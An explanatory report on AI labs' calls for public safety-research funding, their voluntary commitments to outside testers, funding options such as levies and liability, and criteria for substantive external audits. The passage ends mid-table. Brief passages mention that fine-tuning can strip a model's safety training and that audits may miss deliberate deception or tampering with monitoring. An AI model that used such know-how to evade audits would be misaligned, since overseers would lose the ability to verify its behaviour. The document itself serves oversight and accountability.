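# AI developers' calls for public funding of safety research, and their engagement with outside evaluators, civil society and regulators

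## Who the outside actors are and what the labs have promised them

A small number of companies, known in the field as labs, develop frontier AI models, which are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of their day. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Labs do safety research, which aims to prevent AI from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. They have also asked for public funding of this research, meaning taxpayers' money that a government body either spends itself or grants to others. One argument for public funding is that safety findings are a public good, because one party's use of them does not use them up and nobody can easily exclude others from them. A rival proposal is a levy, a compulsory charge on labs that would pay for research or oversight.

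External safety actors are the people and organisations outside the labs that study, test, criticise or regulate the labs' systems for safety. A lab's engagement with them is substantive if they can learn things the lab did not choose to show them, say publicly what they learned, and affect a decision. If any of these is missing, the engagement is nominal. In 2023 and 2024 the labs made them a series of voluntary public promises. Most remain formally in place in November 2026, although the US presidency has since changed hands and the US testing body has changed its name twice.

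### Four groups of outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests AI models and funds research. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The centre made its current agreements with the labs while it was still called CAISI.

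Some of this testing needs little from a lab. The benchmark that FedScoop described came from Scale AI, a data company working with the centre, and has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the company does not release the questions. Pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's public release, depends on the lab because only the lab has the model. Testers often also want a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

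Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both lab and government that test models or review a lab's safety claims. METR measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can finish on their own. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, SecureBio tests whether they can help with biological weapons, and Irregular tests how skilled they are at cyberattacks. Evaluators need access to models and information about how the lab trained and safeguarded them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that labs typically grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR or Apollo, so they know these contracts first-hand, but their employers would also have more work if auditing spread.

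Academic and independent researchers mostly work with what the labs release publicly. They need grants, computing power, and closer access where a lab will give it. They also need protection from the labs, since a company can ban or sue someone who tests its product for faults. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommended "safe harbors" for third-party evaluators, or legal protection for good-faith testing. It also described the industry as systemically opaque in key areas, including testing before release.

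Civil society groups read what labs and governments publish, brief lawmakers and argue for the people AI systems affect, but seldom test models. For this work they need information and a chance to be heard. The privacy group EPIC summarised the labs' first promises for its readers within days, in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Three years later the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), was still asking for verifiable evidence in place of faith in institutions.

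Unlike the other outside actors, lawmakers and regulators can compel a lab to act. In the United States, one recurring dispute between them and the labs is over preemption, where a national law overrides state laws on the same matter.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). xAI did not sign in any of the three rounds.

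The full text appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Four of its eight items directly concern outsiders:

- The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, for all major public releases of new models within scope. They would draw on independent experts and look at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias.
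- They promised to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, and in that work to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate".
- They promised bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
- They promised a public report on each significant new model within scope, with the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

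The companies also promised to advance safety research themselves, including work on interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs) and on resistance to misuse. They did not say how much they would spend, and the document contained no request for public money.

A company could keep the red-teaming promise by using experts it had picked and paid. The commitments gave no government body the right to access a model before release, and no evaluator the right to publish its own findings. The Associated Press reported on the day of the announcement, in a story that PBS News ran as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), that some of the promises called for third-party oversight but nobody had specified who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. When it announced the September round in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional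 Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House said that independent experts would carry out the testing "in part".

In July, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company trailing the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without those promises covering it. The September version, which the White House published as *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closed this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own most advanced one. But it loosened other terms. Red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations, and companies had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant" to the model's capabilities and use. The copy on OpenAI's website, *Moving AI governance forward*, has the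 July scope.

These commitments still stand, at least on paper. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but did not say whose regulations would count or who would decide when that had happened. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the companies' promises. Nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance, and judging by the public record, the companies have kept their promises very unevenly.

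In 2023 the White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, but the federal government's newest measures are also voluntary. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains further promises on controls and audits. Arnold & Porter advise clients that voluntary promises like these can in time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them.

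### The Frontier Model Forum

Within a week of the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI acted on the promise of a forum by founding the Frontier Model Forum, a joint industry body for setting safety standards and exchanging information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, bringing it to the six members that Wang and colleagues list. Under the 2023 text, such a body could share information about advances in capability, emerging threats and attempts to get round safeguards, and could run technical working groups. But the Forum's members are all companies, so a lab that shares a finding there informs its competitors, which may well make everyone safer, but does not thereby inform evaluators, universities or the public.

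### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul. The sixteen signatories included xAI and several organisations from Europe, Asia and the Middle East, among them Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The policy database AGORA holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories reaffirmed the White House items almost item by item, so companies that had missed the 2023 rounds also committed to external red-teaming and rewards for outside bug-finders.

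The companies' main new promise was that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. It would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds.

Under the framework, companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent evaluators or their home governments, and define their thresholds with input from trusted actors. They should tell the public how they are carrying out the promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, and share more sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments. They should also explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society,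 academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework and the companies' adherence to it.

Because of those three words, a company that involves nobody can keep this last promise by saying so. For outsiders, the Seoul commitments mostly added a duty on the labs to describe their engagement, which is useful to anyone comparing the labs but much weaker than a duty to engage.

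The Seoul commitments have no end date, though signatories may change their approach if they publish their reasons. The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists signatories added as late as February 2025. That month, OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it remained committed to its promises from earlier summits.

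### The first testing agreements

Neither set of commitments gave government testers access to models. That took separate arrangements, and Britain's came first. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their systems to pre-deployment testing. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The responsible ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when the magazine asked whether voluntary promises were enough.

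On 29 August 2024, NIST announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute had signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and work with each company on research into how to evaluate risks, according to the copy of the release in AIwire's *US AI Safety Institute Collaborates with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two labs, PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing*. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The announcement came while California was debating a controversial AI bill, Bloomberg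 Government noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024).

CAISI has since renegotiated those two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public account of the present terms. The emphasis has moved to national security, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings and the participation of evaluators from other agencies. Developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

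Five companies have now agreed to provide early access, up from two in 2024, but the US centre that receives it is in worse shape than it was then. The Associated Press found in November 2026 that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, in a story that La Nación carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will now influence the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it standing and money.

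### Why public money and outside access belong together

OpenAI is among those who want the centre to have more money, and by August 2026 it had asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding and support, according to the same Associated Press story. The request is easy to defend, because the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. But the centre examines OpenAI's unreleased models by agreement with the company, and a larger budget would not give it access to a model if OpenAI withheld one.

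Much of the safety research that labs would like taxpayers to support also depends on the labs' cooperation. A government can pay for salaries and computers, but researchers can examine an unreleased model, a version without refusals or the record of how a lab trained it only if the lab consents or a law compels it to give them access. A lab that asks for public funding therefore also decides how much outsiders can see of its systems, and so much of what research the money can support. Theoretical work needs no lab's permission, and researchers can learn a lot from models that developers have released for anyone to download. They depend on the labs most when they study the newest and most capable systems, which are the ones that worry people most.

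Testers with access also need money, because a tester with the right model but too few staff will miss things. Even a tester with both serves the public poorly if its results stay private. Brundage and colleagues describe labs' influence over publication as a problem of private contracts, but an unpublished evaluation is no more useful to outsiders when taxpayers have paid for it.

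## The economic case for public money, and the case for making labs pay

In 1959, Richard Nelson set out the economic case for public funding of basic science. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) made the case for research in general.

Arrow treated research as the production of information, which can be expensive to create but costs very little to pass on. Once a finding exists, society gains most if everybody can use it for free. But a firm that gives its findings away earns nothing from them and has little reason to pay for more. Selling them is difficult because buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A buyer can also copy it for others at almost no cost, employees take it when they change jobs, and patents protect only part of it. A firm can keep a finding secret, but then fewer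 people benefit. Arrow concluded that firms would spend too little on research, and that the shortfall would be worst in basic research, whose results are mostly used in other research.

Economists call the benefits that reach other firms spillovers. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) explains that spillovers raise society's return on research but not the return to the firm that paid for it. Arrow proposed that research be financed by "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria". He also had in mind research institutes paid for jointly by industry, government and philanthropists. So the theory supports collective funding but does not settle whether taxpayers should provide it.

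### Which safety research fits the argument

The economic case for public money fits shared evaluation methods well. If someone devises a reliable test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, every lab, evaluator and regulator can use it. The case also fits basic alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, if the researchers publish it.

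Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes exploratory work of this kind from small improvements to established techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Labs have refined that technique extensively at their own expense. Many experts doubt that such refinements will be enough for more capable systems, and some want designs with mathematically verifiable safety guarantees. Trout suspects that spillovers and high upfront costs leave exploratory research underfunded, and he calls public grants "essential". He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has no obvious stake in grants.

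Safeguards for a single product are a poor fit for public funding. A filter that one lab tunes to its own chatbot mainly protects that lab's customers and reputation, and may be of little use to anyone else. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), companies generally have market reasons to make their products safe, although those reasons weaken if customers cannot tell how safe a product is.

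*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the incentives to invest in safety when one AI provider sells to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose reputations suffer if their chatbots give customers bad legal advice, and each can pay for extra safety training. Competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates return only part of the value of a safer model. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum safety level raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market. None of this investment requires public money, but the model covers everyday faults such as toxic output and leaves out catastrophic risks, where the case for public funding is strongest.

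Underfunding alone does not make a project worth public support. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a study of which safety research companies are likely to do themselves, advises other funders to also consider how promising the approach is, whether it could do harm, and whether the institution is well placed to pursue it. Universities, for instance, may be particularly suited to interpretability research.

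### A worked example

Suppose a research result costs 10 to produce and is worth 4 to each of five labs and 20 to everyone else, for a total value of 40. A lab that paid for it alone would lose 6, so no lab does. A levy of 2 on each lab would cover the cost and leave every lab 2 better off.

The labs might manage this without a law. Any three of them could split the cost and still come out slightly ahead, since the result is worth 12 to the three together. But the other two would gain 4 each without paying, so each lab would rather let three others pay. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum can try to broker a deal, but it cannot make a lab join. A levy can make the labs contribute, so nothing in the example so far requires taxpayers' money.

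If the cost rises to 30, the research is still worth doing, because its total value is 40, but the labs' joint benefit of 20 no longer covers the cost. If the labs paid 4 each, they would break even and leave a gap of 10. Taxpayers could fill it and still be 10 better off. Alternatively, the law could make labs liable for outsiders' losses. If outsiders' benefit of 20 consists of harm that the research would prevent, and each lab would otherwise owe an equal share of the damages, the research becomes worth 8 to each lab. The labs would then gain by splitting the full cost of 30.

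| Who pays | If the result costs 10 | If the result costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One lab alone | That lab loses 6 | That lab loses 26 |
| Five labs in equal shares | Each lab gains 2 | Each lab loses 2 |
| Five labs at 4 each, taxpayers the rest | No gap for taxpayers to fill | Labs break even, everyone else gains 10 |
| Five labs in equal shares, with liability | Each lab gains 6 | Each lab gains 2 |

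The table compares each arrangement with doing no research under the same liability rules. Labs would still need to share costs under liability, because a lab that paid for the cheaper result alone would spend 10 for something worth 8 to it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes the related point that under liability only the developers, rather than countless potential victims, have to organise to pay for the research.

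### The case that whoever creates a risk should pay

A government could also impose a levy of 6 on each lab without changing the liability rules. Each lab would then lose 2, and the levy would have to be justified by the labs' responsibility for the risk. On this view, much of the 20 is harm that the labs' own products would cause, so preventing it is not a favour to the public, and taxpayers who funded the research would be potential victims paying for their own protection.

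The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the underlying problem as a typical market failure. Many potential harms from AI fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customer, such as victims of fake intimate images, so the cost of making a product does not reflect its full cost to society. It adds that a firm that spends heavily on reducing risk may fall behind faster competitors. A levy on all labs would ease that problem because the firm's competitors would also have to pay.

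One reply is that labs are not responsible for every risk that safety research addresses. Some harm will come from criminals, or from models whose foreign developers never pay the levy. Governments already pay for defence against hostile states and epidemics, and could reasonably pay to defend against AI-assisted attacks too. This is a good argument for splitting the cost between governments and labs, but labs should still pay for the risks they create.

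Labs may also pass the cost of safety research on to their customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power between customers (45 percent), research to make its models more capable (50 percent) and safety research (5 percent). A regulator that wants more safety research can take computing power from customers, who get less service now, or from capability research, which delays better models. Under the paper's main assumptions, taking it from customers harms them less overall if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of the lab's computing power once the period of rapid development ended. Below that level, capability research should contribute as well. Gan also cites one lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers. With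 a similar split in the model, taking computing power from capability research harms customers less. These results depend on assumed risks and rates of progress, but they show that the burden of required safety spending need not fall mainly on a lab's users.

### Levies, user fees, liability and required shares

A levy could be a percentage of revenue or a charge on computing power. Gan notes that the economist Jones has asked whether a tax on the chips used for AI should fund safety research. A flat charge raises money but does not reward a lab for being careful. Trout gives the example of American nuclear operators, whose fees for government indemnity depended on a plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not reduce the fee.

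Trout's 2024 proposal would tie the charge to risk. Developers of large models would pay a fee for each training run, based on a regular survey of experts about the likelihood of various disasters. The survey would include the developers, who know their systems best but have a motive to play down the danger. To encourage honesty, the government would reward answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. It could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

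Some of the revenue would pay for safety research. Labs would contribute to projects of their choice, and the government would top up each project by a formula that favours those with many contributors. In the standard version, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five labs give $1 each, the project receives $25, but if one lab gives $5, it receives $5. Trout says the scheme would need defences against labs colluding to attract larger top-ups, and that both methods need more testing.

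User fees pay for a specific service. Drug makers pay the US Food and Drug Administration when they ask it to review a new medicine, and the agency uses the money to employ reviewers. Labs could pay for government testing of their models in the same way. But a drug maker pays because it cannot sell the medicine without approval, whereas labs give the American testing centre access voluntarily. A fee might lead some labs to stop giving access, unless the law made testing compulsory. Fees are also a poor way to pay for basic research, because no particular company has ordered it.

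Liability gives labs a reason to look for dangers before anyone is hurt. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls for developers to be legally accountable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. But victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular system, no company can pay damages beyond what it owns, and the worst catastrophes might leave no court to award them. To address this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases that suggest a risk of catastrophe. Trout doubts that courts could estimate the connection between the smaller harm and the larger risk well, and thinks companies might see spending on good lawyers as a safer investment than good safety research.

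Compulsory insurance could turn liability into a source of research money. Trout's 2025 article recommends that the major labs insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would save money whenever research made accidents less likely, and all its members would share the cost of that research. The American nuclear industry created something similar after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and conducts research, and a mutual insurer uses the inspections to set premiums. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, since another insurer already covered the industry's liability before the accident, and federal regulators can still revoke an operator's licence.

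Trout likes the idea of a single body doing most of the research, because it would capture the benefits that otherwise spill over to competitors. Arrow's analysis suggests a drawback, because nobody knows which line of research will succeed when a field is young, so it makes sense to start many and gradually drop the weaker ones. Trout accepts that insurers would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on their customers' products, so someone else would have to fund that work.

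A required share would oblige each lab to spend a fixed part of its research budget on safety. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues asked both technology companies and public funders to commit at least one third. They argued that safety deserved funding comparable to the effort to make AI more powerful, when only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. They gave no calculation to support the one-third figure. Their list of safety topics ranged from loss of control to bias, so a lab could meet the target while spending much less than a third on catastrophic risks.

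Such a share would grow with the labs' budgets, and the money would reach researchers who already have access to the newest models. But a lab could relabel product work as safety research. Gan points out that outsiders can measure computing power fairly well but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research, especially as real safety work can also make a model more capable. And if each of the five labs in the example produced the same result and kept it secret, together they would spend 50 on something worth 40. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose proposal Gan discusses, would avoid this duplication by reserving a minimum share of computing power for *transparent* safety research.

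### Whether lab money or public money leaves researchers freer

The main objection to lab money is that it can influence research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It describes how a company can use grants to look responsible, sway a university's decisions, shape what individual scientists study and find academics who are receptive to its views. Even if nobody falsifies a result, a researcher who hopes for another grant may avoid questions that would embarrass the sponsor, such as whether the company should have released a model at all.

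This concern applies most strongly to grants that a lab hands out itself, and to research by its own staff. A levy weakens the connection, because labs must pay it regardless of who receives the money or what the research finds. Labs could still lobby for a lower rate or for seats on the committee that awards the grants. A funding body that was funded by a charge on training runs would also lose income if regulators restricted training. A legislature could reduce these pressures by fixing the rate in law and keeping labs off the committee.

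Trout's matching scheme offers less protection than a plain levy because the labs' contributions decide which projects receive top-ups. The government would have some control over the agenda because it would choose the risks in the survey. But a study designed to show that a widely used safeguard does not work could be valuable to the public and still attract no money from labs.

Public money has a different weakness, its dependence on politics. The American testing centre, for example, has stopped publishing its research even though taxpayers fund it. Governments may also choose projects badly. Arrow cited the economist Charles Hitch, who thought officials avoided risky research and centralised decisions too much. A government can partly address these problems by funding several bodies for years at a time and letting scientists choose the projects.

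Who pays for research is a separate question from who does it. Nelson (2006), revisiting his 1959 paper in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, still thought that universities and public laboratories were generally better places for basic research than companies, because they were readier to publish what they found. But he had come to think that market failure alone was too simple an explanation for public support of university research, and that the explanation also had to consider how scientific communities work. A levy on labs could pay for research at a university, and a government grant could pay for research inside a lab, where the company might still control publication. Independence depends at least as much on the terms of the grant as on the source of the money, above all on who chooses the question and whether the researcher can publish an unwelcome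 answer.

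## What separates substantive engagement from nominal engagement

Who controls the question and the answer matters as much in outside testing of a lab's model as in grant-funded research. Readers can seldom tell from an announcement who had that control, because a phrase like "external testing" can cover very different arrangements.

### Arnstein's ladder

American planners had the same trouble with the phrase "citizen participation" in the 1960s. Federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods called for residents to take part, and many cities involved them without letting them decide anything. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, ranked what the cities were doing by how much power it gave residents. She had been the chief adviser on participation in one of the programmes, Model Cities. Her ladder has eight rungs in three groups:

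- Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, are not participation at all. Officials put residents on committees to win their support, or set out to cure them of supposed failings.
- Informing, consultation and placation are tokenism. Residents may hear about a plan, comment on it or give advice from a few seats on a board, but officials still decide.
- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control give residents real power. They negotiate with officials as partners, hold most of the votes or run the programme themselves.

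Much of the article describes how officials keep people off the upper rungs. They tell residents about a plan only when it is nearly finished, fill the residents' seats with people they picked themselves, or ask for opinions without explaining the options. In survey after survey, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds, but nobody had told them free health insurance was a possibility.

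Residents in Philadelphia won more power after the city asked community leaders to endorse a 400-page funding application they had not helped write. The leaders threatened a protest, then rewrote the section on participation. They gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and the right to hold back plans until the city had settled any disagreement with them. The city council kept the final veto, so this was partnership rather than control. For Arnstein, partnership also meant that neither side could change the ground rules alone. About fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those cities negotiated only because residents were angry.

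Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation only partly fits AI labs. The residents it describes claimed a right to govern their own neighbourhood, whereas an evaluator offers expertise, and an evaluator that ran the lab would be checking its own work. Citizen control is therefore the wrong goal for evaluators, although the public's claim to a say in AI is closer to the residents' claim. It is still useful to ask of any evaluation when the outsider became involved, who chose them and who can change the rules.

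### Kinds of access

Model Cities residents could at least walk around their neighbourhood. An evaluator sees only as much of an unreleased model as the lab allows. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets evaluators send inputs to a model and study its outputs, much as a customer can.
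- Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while working on an input). Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the lab built, tested and uses the model, such as training data, code and internal test results.

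Black-box tests can find faults but cannot rule out others, because nobody can try every input. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to conservatives and liberals. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect sample answers and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal activations encode the user's politics. If they do not, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way, though methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

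Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples, so an evaluator who can fine-tune a model may find dangerous abilities that don't appear in its normal answers. With outside-the-box information, evaluators can see what the lab has already tested and look elsewhere.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum, because outputs are direct evidence of how a particular system behaves in practice, auditors can easily repeat the tests, and the lab runs fewer risks than with deeper access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues argue, since a minimum can be too little for some purposes. Black-box access may be enough to find out whether a chatbot gives bad answers to common medical questions, but it is not enough to rule out a rare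 or hidden danger.

### How much confidence an audit can justify

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The conclusion may be unfavourable, so a high level does not mean the lab did well.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can justify | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
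| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; limited internal information | Standard tests and company documents revealed no glaring problem | Abilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; safety documents; staff interviews | The auditor's own evidence supports the claims it examined | Problems in areas it did not sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
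| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision; continuous monitoring | The conclusion is highly likely to be true | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams; tamper-evident records; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | The conclusion holds even if the lab is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of cheating |

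At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 3, an auditor could say that records of the lab's computing power rule out any large, undisclosed training run.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. They consider these dates uncertain and their cost estimates rough.

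Even a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company. A lab may have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier version that only its own staff use. It may loosen a filter a week after the audit, or take a model that behaves well in conversation and give it tools to act on its own. It may also store the model's weights carelessly even though its public service is well guarded. Auditors at the lower levels can easily miss these problems because they see only part of the company.

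The levels mostly measure how much an auditor can find out. A lab could allow a thorough audit and then withhold the report, so Brundage and colleagues propose separate rules for independence and reporting.

### Seven criteria

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared thirteen audit schemes from other fields, including nursing homes, organic food and company accounts, and reviewed research on what makes audits work. It concluded that if a company chooses and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor can examine and has to do little afterwards, the audit may be no different in practice from one the company does itself. These findings, the ladder and the work on access suggest seven criteria for an engagement with a lab.

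*Depth of access* is sufficient if outsiders can see enough to test the claim they are assessing. Public information is rarely enough to test claims about a lab's internal safeguards. All thirteen schemes gave auditors some access to confidential information.

*Timing* is right if the lab receives findings while it can still act on them. Even testing before release may come too late, for instance if the lab has announced a launch date and receives the results the night before. Some decisions also come much earlier, since a lab can use a model internally months before releasing it to customers.

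The third criterion is *who chooses the outsider and the questions*. When car owners can choose who inspects their vehicles, they favour lenient inspectors. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped frame the questions for its own audit. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation for just one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. A regulator or an accreditation body could choose the auditor instead. If the lab does choose, the outsider should at least set the questions.

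*Financial and governance independence* means that the outsider does not rely on the lab for income or future work, has no stake in it and does not answer to its managers. The best evidence for this criterion is a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors were more accurate when a common pool paid them than when the audited firm did. An analysis of nearly 17,000 factory and supplier audits also found that auditors were more lenient towards places they had inspected before. The case for rotating auditors is weaker, because an auditor who has worked with a company before may understand it better. Independence may be hard to achieve in AI, where an evaluator has only a few possible clients.

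An outsider has *freedom to publish* if it can make its conclusions public without the lab's approval. HireVue made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read its audit. Research is mixed on whether publication improves companies' behaviour. One study found that food businesses complied better when inspection results were public, but others found similar schemes ineffective. Even if the company does not improve, publication is worthwhile because it lets other experts check the auditor's work.

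A lab has a *duty to respond* if it must answer each finding by a set date and explain what it will change, or why it will change nothing. Without this duty, an evaluation resembles consultation on Arnstein's ladder, where people can speak but have no assurance that anyone will consider their views. Brundage and colleagues would also give companies a chance to correct factual errors and record their objections, which is fair as long as the companies cannot dictate the conclusions.

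Finally, the lab should face *a consequence if it ignores a finding or ends the arrangement*. A release might have to wait, a certificate might lapse, or the evaluator might have to inform a regulator. Somebody also has to check that the lab makes the changes it promised. Facebook said it had stopped housing and job advertisements from discriminating against minority users, and only repeated audits revealed that the discrimination continued.

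Access, choice and independence largely determine whether outsiders can learn what the lab did not choose to show. Freedom to publish determines whether the public hears what they found, and the other three criteria determine whether the findings can affect a decision. Adding the seven into a single score would be a mistake, because deep access does not make up for a ban on publishing. Raji and colleagues also suspect that access may matter only when auditors are independent. They acknowledge that their evidence is selective and comes from many fields, so the criteria are a reasonable inference from other industries but have not been tested for AI.

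### Two engagements with the same press release

Two labs could each truthfully announce that an independent organisation tested their new model for three weeks before release and that its findings informed the lab's decision, even if the contracts differed on four of the seven criteria.

| Criterion | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Grey-box access, a helpful-only version and internal test results | The same |
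| Timing | Testing ends two weeks before the release decision | The same |
| Choice of outsider and questions | The lab picks the evaluator and gives it a list of 40 tests | An accreditation body picks the evaluator, which designs its own tests |
| Independence | The lab pays a fixed fee in advance; the evaluator has no shares in the lab and sells it nothing else | The same |
| Freedom to publish | Only with the lab's approval | Conclusions become public after 30 days, without dangerous details or trade secrets |
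| Duty to respond | None | The lab answers each finding in writing before it decides on release |
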